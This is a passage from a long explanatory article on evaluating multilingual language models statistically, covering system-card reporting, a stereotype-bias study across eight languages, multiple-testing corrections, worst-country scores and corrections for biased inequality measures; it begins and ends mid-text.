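The mean score was 1.87 out of 5. The 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 2.47, and the eight closed ones averaged 0.75. About a third of the releases reported no multilingual test. Only one of the eight closed models came with a list of the languages tested, and none came with a breakdown of the languages in its training data. Only three releases, all open-weight, reported a contamination check.

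Contamination can distort comparisons between languages by inflating some scores more than others. Uppadhyay and colleagues gave seven models an original question and four reworded versions and asked them to pick out the original. On MGSM, the set of school mathematics problems, the models recognised 44.0% of the English originals and 29.6% of those in other languages. Guessing would give 20%. Part of the gap between languages may come from the method, which works less well in languages where the rewording is poor.

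Safety testing was even more limited. Only four of the 23 releases reported safety tests in several languages: Tiny Aya and Command A from Cohere, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic. The other 19 either reported safety tests only in English or reported none.

A developer could score 5 without publishing results for each language. None of the five criteria requires separate scores or confidence intervals, so a release could meet all of them with one average over 42 languages and a list of those languages. Kreutzer and colleagues published a stricter checklist, which includes scores for each language, significance tests for all of them and an estimate of statistical power.

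### Language results in two system cards

A system card is a document on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes when it releases the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives the results of two multilingual tests, each as a single average. On Global MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, Fable 5.1 scored 94.0% and its predecessor scored 93.6%. On MILU, which covers ten Indian languages and English, they scored 93.0% and 92.9%. The card has no table by language and gives no confidence interval for either average, although it gives 95% intervals for the health tests just before them.

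The 94.0% could be an average of 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the 42nd, and the improvement of 0.4 points could include a loss of 16 points in one language. Such extreme results may be unlikely, but readers cannot rule them out. Anthropic says that "output quality varies by language".

Small samples are probably not the reason for leaving out the separate scores. The original MMLU test has about 14,000 questions. If Anthropic used all of them in each language, the margin of error for one language would be only about 0.4 points at this level of accuracy.

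Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, contains the same statement about output quality. It covers Global MMLU, MILU and INCLUDE (the predecessor of INCLUDE-2.0) in less than two pages. The September card drops INCLUDE, the only one of the three tests that covers local knowledge from many parts of the world.

The September card does give margins of error for safety, but only for all languages together. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation), 94.67% of the responses were harmless, with a margin of error of 0.73 percentage points, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic traced most of the gap to requests about illegal drugs but did not break the results down by language. If each language had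 the same number of requests, a failure rate of 37% in one language and zero in the other six would also produce the 94.67% average.

Anthropic also tested how often the model refused harmless requests in the same seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused 0% of them. With a combined rate this low, a high refusal rate in any one language is almost impossible.

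## Seventy tests for stereotype bias, and how to correct for chance findings

When a study publishes a result for every language, it may report dozens of differences, some of which are due to chance. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) tested ten open models for stereotyping in English and seven other languages, which makes 70 comparisons with English. The model's average stereotype score was lower outside English in all 70, and 28 of these drops remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

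### Scoring pairs of sentences

Each test item has a short context and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. For example, a nurse finishes a night shift, and either "she" or "he" is exhausted. Of the 362 English items, 200 come from StereoSet and 125 from BBQ, two widely used tests, and Kumar wrote the other 37. Google Translate produced the versions in Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Swahili. In 37 translations the two continuations became identical, often because the language's pronouns do not mark gender, and Kumar removed these.

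Kumar's main score reflects how strongly the model prefers one continuation as well as which one it prefers. A model assigns a probability to every token of a continuation. If G₁ is the geometric mean of these probabilities for the stereotyped continuation and G₂ the same for the other one, then

stereotype score = G₁ / (G₁ + G₂).

With means of 0.30 and 0.20, the score is 0.60, where 0.5 means no preference. Averaging over tokens keeps a long continuation from scoring badly just because it is long. But languages split into tokens differently, so scores in two languages are never in exactly the same units.

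The ten models averaged 0.536 in English, and their averages in the other languages ranged from 0.505 in Swahili to 0.528 in Spanish. They preferred the stereotyped continuation on 63% of the English items and 51% of the Swahili ones.

### How far does the score move when the language stays the same?

Translation changes a sentence's wording and length as well as its language, and rewording alone can change a score. To measure this effect, Kumar used Google Translate to translate every English item into German, Finnish and Japanese and back. Claude Opus 5.5 also rewrote 100 items directly. A model's noise floor is the difference between its average scores on the original and reworded items, when nothing relevant has changed. The median floor over the ten models was 0.002 for German, 0.008 for Finnish and 0.010 for Japanese. The average drop in Spanish, 0.007, is within this range, while the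 drop in Hindi, 0.030, is above it.

Like a distance on the values map, the floor ignores direction, so chance alone keeps it above zero. The changes in single items had a standard deviation of about 0.20. For n items, the expected gap is

0.20 × √(2 / (π × n)),

or 0.008 for 360 items. Most of the noise floor therefore comes from the limited number of items, and the floor is itself uncertain. On the 92 usable items that Claude had rewritten, the German round trip gave a floor of 0.030 instead of 0.002, purely because of which items they were. A developer with only those 92 items might have dismissed even the Hindi result as noise. Kumar uses the floor as a yardstick for the size of a gap and leaves the question of chance to a separate test.

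### Flipping signs at random

That test starts from paired differences, each item's score in translation minus its score in English. If the language had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. In a sign-flip permutation test, a program gives every difference a random sign, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times (20,000 in Kumar's case). The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

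Suppose five items changed by −0.10, −0.06, −0.05, −0.02 and +0.03, an average of −0.04. There are 32 ways to assign signs to five numbers, and six of them give an average at least 0.04 from zero, so p = 6/32, or 0.19. If all five changes had been negative, p would still be 2/32, or 0.06, so this test can never give a significant result at the 5% level with only five items.

With 360 items, the standard error of the average change is about 0.208 / √360 = 0.011, so a drop must reach about 0.021 for p to fall below 0.05. The average drops in Spanish, French, Chinese and Arabic are smaller than that, although some individual models had larger drops.

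### Three corrections applied to one list

If the language made no difference anywhere, 70 tests at the 5% level would still produce 3.5 false findings on average, the same problem as with the forty countries at the start. Language researchers have long known about this problem. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, said that the field's practice of comparing algorithms on many datasets was statistically unjustified and proposed a framework for testing those comparisons together.

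To compare the common corrections, suppose that ten tests give the p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest. Six are under 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
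| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| **Findings** | 6 without correction | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here ten, and two p-values fall below the resulting threshold of 0.005. This guarantees that the chance of one or more false findings is at most 5%, because that chance cannot exceed the sum of the ten 0.5% risks.

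Holm's method gives the same guarantee with slightly easier thresholds. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the third with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here it stops at 0.012, so it also finds two significant results. If the second p-value had been 0.0052, only Holm would have counted it. Holm never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni, whose only advantage is that it is simpler.

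The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all declared findings. The threshold for the kth smallest p-value is k × 0.05/10. The largest p-value within its threshold counts as a finding, and so does every smaller one. Here, the fifth is the largest that passes, so the first five count. A p-value can therefore count even if it misses its own threshold. For example, if the third were 0.016, it would miss its threshold of 0.015 but still count because the fifth passes.

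This is a weaker guarantee. Over many studies, the share of false findings averages at most 5%, but a single list of five could contain two false ones. That risk may be acceptable when choosing languages to investigate further, but less so when publicly accusing a model of failing a particular country.

Researchers often report the result as a q-value, which is roughly the p-value multiplied by the number of tests and divided by the p-value's rank. The fifth-smallest p-value has a q-value of 0.024 × 10 / 5 = 0.048, just under the 5% limit.

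The choice of correction can matter less than the amount of data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares the methods on simulated evaluations with right-or-wrong scores, where all three missed most of the real effects. Bonferroni detected a real effect in 21.0% of cases, Holm in 21.9% and Benjamini–Hochberg in 26.0%.

Kumar applied Benjamini–Hochberg to all 70 tests. Since 28 passed, the p-value threshold was 28 × 0.05/70 = 0.02, which corresponds to a drop of about 0.025. If the method works as intended, one or two of the 28 findings may be false. Bonferroni would have lowered the threshold to 0.0007, which corresponds to a drop of about 0.037. Only ten of the 70 drops were that large. None of the 30 comparisons between original and reworded English was significant after correction.

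### Tests that share their data

The guarantees of Bonferroni and Holm hold however the tests depend on each other. When tests share data, false findings tend to occur together, so fewer studies contain any, but those that do may contain several. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Without correction, the six pairwise tests produced at least one false difference in 19% of runs, compared with 26% if the tests had been independent. Bonferroni reduced this to 4.2%, which means it was slightly stricter than necessary.

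Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after it. One of those three was not significant under a second defensible method, which gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033. Calling one method's result a finding and the other's a failure gives a false impression of certainty.

The guarantee of the Benjamini–Hochberg method is more fragile. Statisticians have proved it for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. For about twenty years, they also believed that it held under any correlation for two-sided tests, which look for changes in either direction. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this with a counterexample that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. In that example, the true false discovery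 rate exceeds 1.04% at a nominal rate of 1%. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) showed that the excess can be larger, with a worst case of at least 6.3% at a nominal 5%.

These results should not worry most evaluators, because the examples were built to break the method, and earlier simulations had found no violation. A modified version that is safe under any dependence between tests divides the 5% by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., with one term per test. For the ten p-values above, the divisor is 2.93 and only the smallest p-value remains significant. Bonferroni finds two significant results and is also safe under any dependence, so the modified version offers little for a short list.

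### Ten models reading one translation

The tests' dependence on one another matters more for interpreting the 28 findings. All ten models were tested on the same Hindi sentences, so the significant drops in eight models' Hindi scores are not eight independent confirmations. If Google Translate weakened the stereotypes in some of those sentences, many models would score lower together.

Kumar's data show how strong this effect is. When an item's score changed between English and Hindi, the changes in any two models had an average correlation of 0.43. Ten results with that correlation contain as much information about Hindi as

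10 / (1 + 9 × 0.43) = 2.1

independent ones. Even a thousand models would be worth only 2.3.

All ten models scored lower in Spanish than in English. If each model were independently as likely to score higher as lower, all ten would score lower only once in 1,024 tries. An interval for the gap, based on the variation between models, runs from 0.002 to 0.011 and so excludes zero. But that interval only covers how other models of this kind would do on the same sentences, and a claim about stereotyping in Spanish has to hold for other sentences too.

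Kumar therefore repeated the analysis with items as the unit. For each item, Kumar averaged the change over all ten models and subtracted the average change caused by rewording the English version. This gives one number per item, and the permutation test flips the signs of those numbers. The last three columns show the results.

| Language | Average drop | Models with a significant drop | Drop beyond rewording | 95% interval | q-value |
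|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.007 | 0 of 10 | 0.006 | −0.009 to 0.021 | 0.439 |
| French | 0.017 | 1 of 10 | 0.016 | 0.000 to 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Chinese | 0.019 | 3 of 10 | 0.018 | 0.001 to 0.036 | 0.050 |
| Arabic | 0.020 | 5 of 10 | 0.018 | 0.003 to 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Korean | 0.026 | 5 of 10 | 0.025 | 0.008 to 0.041 | 0.008 |
| Swahili | 0.029 | 6 of 10 | 0.028 | 0.010 to 0.046 | 0.008 |
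| Hindi | 0.030 | 8 of 10 | 0.029 | 0.015 to 0.043 | below 0.001 |

The drops in Hindi, Swahili and Korean are clear, those in Arabic, Chinese and French are borderline, and the one in Spanish could easily be chance. Using items as the unit makes the test stricter for Spanish, where the interval is more than three times as wide as the one based on variation between models. But the test also averages ten models, which cancels some of the noise specific to each. The French result is therefore borderline, even though only one model had a significant drop in French.

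Most of the drop comes from StereoSet. On the other 162 items, no single language had a significant drop, but a test on so few items could easily miss one.

Pseudoreplication means treating related measurements as independent evidence. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had to avoid it on a much larger scale. With about 2 billion data points, almost any difference would look significant. The study inserts entities into sentence templates, so it averages all the scores for each entity before testing and uses the number of entities as the sample size.

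### Who decides which tests belong together?

Every correction depends on the family, the set of tests over which it controls the risk of false findings. Kumar treated all 70 comparisons as one family. Splitting them into seven families of ten, one per language, would have changed the thresholds. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests by the claim they support, which is a sensible rule. The worked example below addresses the separate question of whether a claim needs a correction at all.

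In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) used much smaller families of tests. They told four models to answer as, for example, a woman, a Hispanic person or a refugee, and gave them 100 questions in each of 18 subjects. They compared personas within three categories: sex (one pair), ethnicity (six pairs) and migrant type (three pairs). Testing these ten pairs across four models and 18 subjects took 720 tests. Five differences were significant, and two remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

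The correction counted only the pairs within one category, so the threshold was 0.05 for sex, 0.0083 for ethnicity and 0.0167 for migrant type. Across all models and subjects, there were 216 families of tests, each with a 5% risk of a false finding. Correcting for all 720 tests would have set the threshold at 0.00007. To meet it, one persona would have had to get at least 15 questions right that the other got wrong, even if the reverse never happened. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 53% of the physics questions correctly as a migrant and 42% as an expatriate, and even that gap would not have met the threshold.

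Five significant results are also surprisingly few, because chance alone should produce about 36 in 720 tests. This is probably because most personas hardly changed the answers. Qwen 2.5 Plus, for example, scored 96% in psychology with every persona. Sorokovikova and colleagues used McNemar's test, which, as in the Bengali comparison, counts only questions that exactly one side got right. The exact version of the test cannot reach significance with fewer than six such questions. Their results are therefore no evidence of bias, but with 100 questions per subject, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

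When the same researchers asked four models what salary a user should request, 111 of 400 comparisons between personas were significant, compared with the 20 expected by chance. Women often got lower figures than men. By contrast, the personas made almost no difference to test scores.

Researchers can also correct for only some of their tests and say so. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) asked three models for advice in nine areas of life, using Chilean names that suggest high or low social status. They controlled the false discovery rate within each comparison of word use but not across areas, models and measures, so they call their strongest pattern, in job advice, descriptive evidence. This caution is wise because the largest of nine effects will often look impressive by chance. The direction also varied by model, with GPT-4o mini more positive towards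 high-status names and Qwen-2.5 more positive towards low-status ones.

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of family. Kumar found 28 significant drops with the main score, 32 when summing token log-probabilities instead of averaging them, and 39 when counting only which continuation scored higher. The main score gave 41 on StereoSet items alone. Kumar reports all four figures, but a researcher who picked one after seeing the results could apply the correction properly and still exaggerate the evidence.

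### What small tests miss and what they exaggerate

To measure the test's power, Kumar added shifts of known size to the comparisons between original and reworded English, where the true shift should be zero. Each run changed one of the 30 comparisons and repeated the whole analysis. The test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, a shift of 0.04 in 70% and a shift of 0.02 in 19%. It produced no false alarms in 34,800 tests of unchanged comparisons.

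These figures probably understate the power of the main analysis. With a single real shift among 30 tests, Benjamini–Hochberg is almost as strict as Bonferroni and requires a p-value of about 0.0017. In the main analysis, where many drops were significant, the threshold was 0.02.

Still, most of the average drops are between 0.01 and 0.03, where one model's result is often missed. The number of items needed to detect a drop of 0.02 with 80% power is

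(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.208² / 0.02² ≈ 850,

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% threshold, 0.84 to 80% power, and 0.208 is the standard deviation of the changes in single items. That is more than twice as many items as Kumar had in each language, and it applies to a single uncorrected test. With a threshold of 0.02 it would take about 1,100 items, and with Bonferroni over 70 tests about 1,900. Averaging over models helps here. Before correction, the analysis with items as the unit would detect an extra drop of 0.02 in 56% to 79% of runs, depending on the language.

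Programming errors can hide a difference too. In the published StereoSet data, the label 0 marks the anti-stereotype, which is easy to reverse by mistake. When Kumar deliberately made this mistake and also assigned roles to the BBQ answers by their order of appearance, the average English score fell to 0.49 and none of the 70 drops was significant. Planted shifts would not reveal such an error, because the statistical test still works.

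Effects that pass the test are likely to look larger than they are. Suppose the true drop is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.011. Chance makes some measurements too high and others too low, but only the high ones pass the test.

| Threshold | Smallest drop that passes | Chance that a true drop of 0.02 passes | Average measured drop among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no correction) | 0.021 | 45% | 0.030 |
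| 0.02 (Benjamini–Hochberg, 28 of 70) | 0.025 | 31% | 0.033 |
| 0.0007 (Bonferroni, 70 tests) | 0.037 | 6% | 0.042 |

With the Bonferroni correction, the average significant result would be twice the true drop. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) describes this effect, known as the winner's curse, and notes that corrections for multiple tests make it worse because they reduce power. The problem is also serious in medicine. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) found a median power of 13% in the clinical trials it examined, and at that power a significant result overestimates the effect by a factor of about 2.9.

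The same pattern appears in Kumar's results. The only significant drop in French, 0.031 for Qwen2.5, is nearly twice the ten-model average of 0.017. In Hindi, the eight significant drops average 0.034, compared with 0.030 for all ten models. Some of the differences between models may be real, but a developer estimating the size of an effect should use the average over all models or retest the models with significant drops on new items.

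### A lower average with different preferences behind it

Even a drop that is certainly real, as in Hindi, may not mean less bias, because strong preferences in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Kumar therefore checked whether a model's score on an English item predicted its score when the item was reworded in English or translated. The correlation was 0.48 for reworded items and only 0.23 for translated ones.

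In one item, an elderly woman setting up a smartphone either needs constant help or manages alone. Aya-23, an older model related to Aya Expanse, scored 0.83 in English and 0.88 in Chinese, both strongly stereotyped, but 0.32 in Spanish. Across all items, when a model leaned clearly towards the stereotype in English (above 0.55), it still did so after translation in 45% of cases, became roughly neutral in 32% and leaned clearly the other way in 23%. When a model leaned clearly against the stereotype in English, it leaned towards it after translation in 29% of cases.

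The average distance from the neutral score of 0.5 was 0.12 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in six of the other languages, which suggests that the models had not become indifferent. Hindi was lower, at 0.08, because its continuations are longer and averaging over more tokens dilutes the effect of a single differing word. Without that averaging, the Hindi scores were slightly further from neutral than the English ones.

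A low correlation could also mean that the translated scores are mostly noise. Kumar tested this by having another model reword the Hindi and Spanish items within the same language. Scores before and after rewording correlated at 0.84 in Hindi and 0.82 in Spanish. The rewording was mild and left 41% of the text fields unchanged, so these correlations somewhat overstate how stable the scores are. But different models also agreed about as well on the translated items as on the English ones, which would be unlikely if their scores were random.

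Translation errors, such as Google Translate turning the name "Ebony" into the word for the wood, explain only part of the result. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that 69% of the translations fully preserved the contrast between the two continuations. On those alone, the average drop beyond rewording was 0.018, against 0.020 on all translations, and the correlation with English rose only to 0.27. But with fewer items, the drop remained significant only in Hindi. The judge was also a model rather than a native speaker, and may have missed subtler changes of meaning.

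How the test items were chosen may explain much of the drop. Most of them come from benchmarks built to capture stereotypes in English, so the English average is above 0.5. If a model's associations in Korean are equally strong but different, some will match the English stereotypes and others will contradict them, which will bring the Korean average closer to 0.5. For the same reason, a test written in Korean and translated into English could make English look less biased.

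One result does suggest less stereotyping outside English. The BBQ items describe situations with too little information to choose between two people, so the correct answer is "unknown". The models rated "unknown" above both people on 4% of the English items but on 6% to 21% in the other languages. Kumar's score doesn't reflect this difference because it compares only the two people.

To find out whether a model is less biased in another language, a tester needs items about the stereotypes that matter to its speakers. Kumar wrote 21, including some in Korean about university prestige and some in Swahili about tribal affiliation, but left them out of the comparison because they have no English counterpart. A developer could train a model until its average on the translated Korean items was exactly 0.5 and still not reduce a prejudice against graduates of lesser-known universities.

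## Reporting the worst-off country or language

Once a developer has a score for every country or language, the lowest one is an obvious choice for the main result to report. Gains elsewhere can't hide a failure in this worst-group score, as they can in an average. But random error tends to make the lowest score too low, and the effect grows with the number of groups a test covers.

### An argument from Rawls

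Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, proposed choosing the model whose lowest score in any language is highest. If two models tie on the lowest score, the second-lowest decides, and so on. They took this rule from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by how well its worst-off members fare. When neither of two models was at least as good as the other in every language, researchers had usually compared plain averages without giving a reason.

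A theorem from 1976 shows that the rule follows from a few assumptions. One is that a model at least as good in every language is the better model. Another is that narrowing the gap between two languages is an improvement. Suppose model A scores 40% in one language and 90% in another, model B scores 41% and 60%, and the two are equal in all other languages. B's two scores lie between A's, so B is better under this assumption, even though it gains only 1 point in the first language and loses 30 in the second. The choice of model also must not depend on which score belongs to which language, or change when someone rescales all the scores in a way that keeps their order. The theorem also requires a technical condition on the range of available models.

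The assumption about rescaling is the easiest to reject. It makes the size of gains and losses irrelevant, because some rescaling will always make the 1-point gain look bigger than the 30-point loss. But the share of questions a model gets right is a meaningful quantity, so an evaluator can reasonably take the size of a 30-point loss into account.

The same paper gives a second argument for maximising the lowest score, which doesn't require any view about fairness. In the comparison of Aya and Qwen, the winner depended on how much weight English received. A developer who doesn't know the right weights can prepare for the least favourable ones, which put all the weight on the model's worst language. Maximising the lowest score then gives the best guaranteed result. This approach is very cautious, since most developers know something about who will use their model.

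### When one language decides everything

The obvious objection is that a single very hard language can settle the choice. Choudhury and Deshpande applied their rule to published results for four models on nine multilingual tests. XLM-R had the highest average on all nine, but another model, MMTE, had the highest minimum on three:

| Test | XLM-R average | XLM-R lowest | MMTE average | MMTE lowest |
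|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Answering questions (TyDiQA) | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| Finding names in text | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

The rule works well for parts of speech, where choosing MMTE lowers the average by 0.3 points and raises the score in the worst language by 27. For finding names, choosing MMTE lowers the average by 7 points and raises the minimum from 1.3 to 3.9, and a program with either score is useless to speakers of that language. The runner-up, mBERT, had a minimum of 3.6, so a difference of 0.3 points decided the result in a language where no model worked.

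The same would happen today on *Global PIQA*. Even the best score in Ekpeye was close to chance, so choosing a model by its score in that language would mostly reward lucky guesses.

The lowest score may also come from a faulty test. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) re-examined the mathematics test MGSM. Correcting errors in the translations and in the way answers were scored made the gap between languages effectively disappear for the strongest models. A developer who had used the uncorrected test to find the worst language might have spent months trying to improve the model instead of fixing the test. The problems are now easy for the strongest models, so a harder test could still reveal real gaps.

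Choudhury and Deshpande recommend examining languages with unusually high or low scores before applying any rule, and leaving some out if their tests are unreliable. The advice is sensible, but it gives developers an excuse to drop the languages where their models fail. Developers can avoid suspicion by deciding which tests are reliable enough before they see the scores, and by publishing the scores they leave out.

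### Forty equal countries and a lowest score of 60%

Even with perfect translations, the lowest score is misleading. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of 40 countries, and each country has its own 100 questions. The standard error of each score is 4.6 points. Some countries will get an easier set of questions and some a harder one, and the lowest of 40 scores will on average be 2.16 standard errors below the truth:

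70 − 2.16 × 4.6 ≈ 60%.

The highest score will be close to 80%. A developer who publishes the highest and lowest scores will report a 20-point gap between countries that the model serves equally well.

The size of the fall depends on the number of groups and the number of questions. This table gives the expected lowest score when every group's true accuracy is 70%:

| Number of groups | 100 questions each | 400 questions each | 1,600 questions each |
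|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.7% | 67.3% | 68.7% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| 40 | 60.1% | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| 100 | 58.5% | 64.3% | 67.1% |

Quadrupling the number of questions per group halves the fall in the minimum score. Each added group increases the fall by less than the one before, as long as it has its own questions. If a developer instead divides a fixed number of questions among more groups, each score becomes less precise and the minimum falls much faster.

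Giving every country the same questions in translation helps a little, because a hard question then lowers all the scores and does less to separate them. Miller's results on MGSM imply a correlation of 0.28, which would make the expected minimum about 61.6%. Shared questions make the mean less precise but comparisons between countries more precise.

An ordinary confidence interval does not prevent this error. For a country that scores 60%, the 95% interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6% and misses the true value of 70%. In about 57% of such tests, the lowest country's interval would lie entirely below 70%. The interval is valid for a country the developer named in advance, but here the developer picked the country because its score was low.

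The bias can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model to help the country that came last, then tests it again with 100 new questions. Even if the training did nothing, the country's score would rise by about 10 points on average, from 60% to 70%, because of regression to the mean. The developer could detect this by retesting the original model on the same new questions as a control.

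*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of image-recognition tests, describes the same problem. Combining K kinds of object with K visual styles produces K² groups, so the lowest score falls quickly as K grows. The paper also tries a score based on the three worst groups, which is less sensitive to one group scoring low by chance but removes little of the bias. In the example with 40 equal countries, the mean of the three lowest scores would still be about 62%.

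### Why every measure of inequality comes out too high

Differences between groups can mislead, as lowest scores can. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that common measures of these differences are too high on average. Like distances on the values map, these measures can't be negative, so when groups are truly equal, an error in either direction makes them look unequal.

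The researchers, who worked at Twitter, simulated tests on 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups. All six measures they examined were too high, including some that are built into widely used software for checking fairness. For the 40 equal countries, several such measures would on average come out as follows:

| Measure | True value | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score minus lowest | 0 | 20 points |
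| Largest distance from the mean | 0 | 11 points |
| Average distance from the mean | 0 | 3.6 points |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 4.6 points |
| Coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0 | 6.5% |
| Highest score divided by lowest | 1 | 1.33 |

The bias also distorts comparisons between ways of grouping people. If the same 4,000 questions are sorted into four world regions of 1,000 each, the expected gap between the best and worst region is only 3 points. A developer could conclude that the model treats regions almost equally and countries very unequally, when it treats all of them the same.

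For most of these measures there is no simple correction, but the variance (the square of the standard deviation) has one. On average,

observed variance = true variance + mean squared standard error.

To estimate the true variance, an evaluator therefore subtracts the mean squared standard error from the observed variance. Statisticians have used this method since 1954, and medical researchers commonly use it to compare the results of separate trials. Lum and colleagues set negative estimates to zero.

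In the 40 equal countries, the squared standard error is 0.7 × 0.3 / 100 = 0.0021, and the observed variance will also average 0.0021. Subtracting the first from the second leaves zero on average, which is correct because the countries don't differ.

The correction keeps real differences. If the fine-tuned model described at the start began at 70% everywhere, then rose to 73% in 36 countries and fell to 58% in four, the observed variance would average 0.0041, which is a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Subtracting the mean squared standard error of 0.0020 leaves a variance of 0.0021, or a standard deviation of 4.6 points, which matches the true spread. The standard deviations before and after fine-tuning differ only modestly when uncorrected, at 4.6 and 6.4 points, but the correction changes them to 0 and 4.6.

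These are averages over many tests, and a single test can still mislead. If 40 countries were truly equal, about one test in 20 would still give a corrected variance that suggests a true standard deviation of 2.9 points or more. The variance also can't show which countries are behind, or whether the unusual ones score low or high.

It is hard to calculate a reliable confidence interval for the variance. Lum and colleagues tried the bootstrap, the repeated resampling method that Czolgowski and Iyasele used, on 100 groups of 50 people with no true differences between the groups. In 1,000 simulations, none of the 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero, even when the researchers applied the correction to every resample.

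This happens because the original scores already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds about the same amount again. In the 40 equal countries, the variance between resampled scores would average about 0.0042, so subtracting 0.0021 leaves a false variance of 0.0021. Subtracting almost exactly twice as much corrects this. With the double correction, between 93.0% and 99.7% of the intervals contained the true value in the four simulated situations.

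The difference also matters with real data. The researchers trained a program on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then measured how often it recognised high earners of different races and ages. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which would suggest clear inequality between the groups, but the double-corrected intervals included it. Some groups were tiny, with the oldest making up just 0.1% of the test data, so equal treatment was possible but unproven.

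### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

A developer who wants to name the worst country and has 100 questions per country can use the first 50 to find which country scores lowest and only the other 50 to measure its score. If the true score is 70% for all 40 countries, the chosen country will average about 56% on the first half and 70% on the second. The second figure is unbiased because its questions weren't used to choose the country.

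If the model's true score is 58% in four countries and 73% in the rest, one of those four will score lowest in the first half about nine times in ten. In the remaining cases, the second half will give a higher score for a country that isn't among the worst, so this method tends to overestimate the true minimum slightly. It also halves the sample, which makes the margin of error on the chosen country's score about 13 points. The developer can swap the halves and average the two results, which uses all the questions but may combine scores from two different countries.

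Another option is to publish an interval for each country's rank, based on how many countries score significantly higher and how many score significantly lower. If 30 of 40 countries score significantly higher than a country and none score significantly lower, it could rank anywhere from 31st to 40th. Forty countries make 780 pairs, so with 100 questions per country and a Bonferroni correction, two countries' scores must differ by about 25 points for the difference to be significant. If all 40 have the same true score, the interval for the lowest-scoring country will usually run from 1st to 40th.

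Even if the countries really differed, the result with 100 questions per country would be little better, because the 15-point gap between 58% and 73% is too small to rank them reliably with so few questions. With 500 questions per country, the rank intervals for the four countries at 58% would usually cover only about the last nine or ten places.

A third approach is shrinkage, which moves each score towards the mean:

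adjusted score = mean + B × (score − mean),

where B = true variance / (true variance + squared standard error). If the countries are equal, the estimated true variance will be close to zero and all the scores will move almost to 70%. Herlihy and colleagues use a regression model for a similar purpose, because raw scores are unbiased but very noisy in small groups. In the diabetes data they studied, almost half the groups had fewer than 25 patients.

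Shrinkage makes scores more accurate on average, but it can hide the failures that separate country scores were supposed to reveal. In the example with four real losses, B is about 0.5, so the formula treats about half of a country's shortfall as noise. A country with a true accuracy of 58% would get an adjusted score of about 65% on average. Adjusted scores are useful for ranking countries whose tests differ in size, but a developer should publish the raw scores and their intervals alongside them.

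### Is Bulgaria really last?

With enough data, the worst group can be clear without any of these methods. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model every question 20 times and used its most common answer. On each question, a respondent's alignment score is

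1 − (difference between the two answers / number of answer options).

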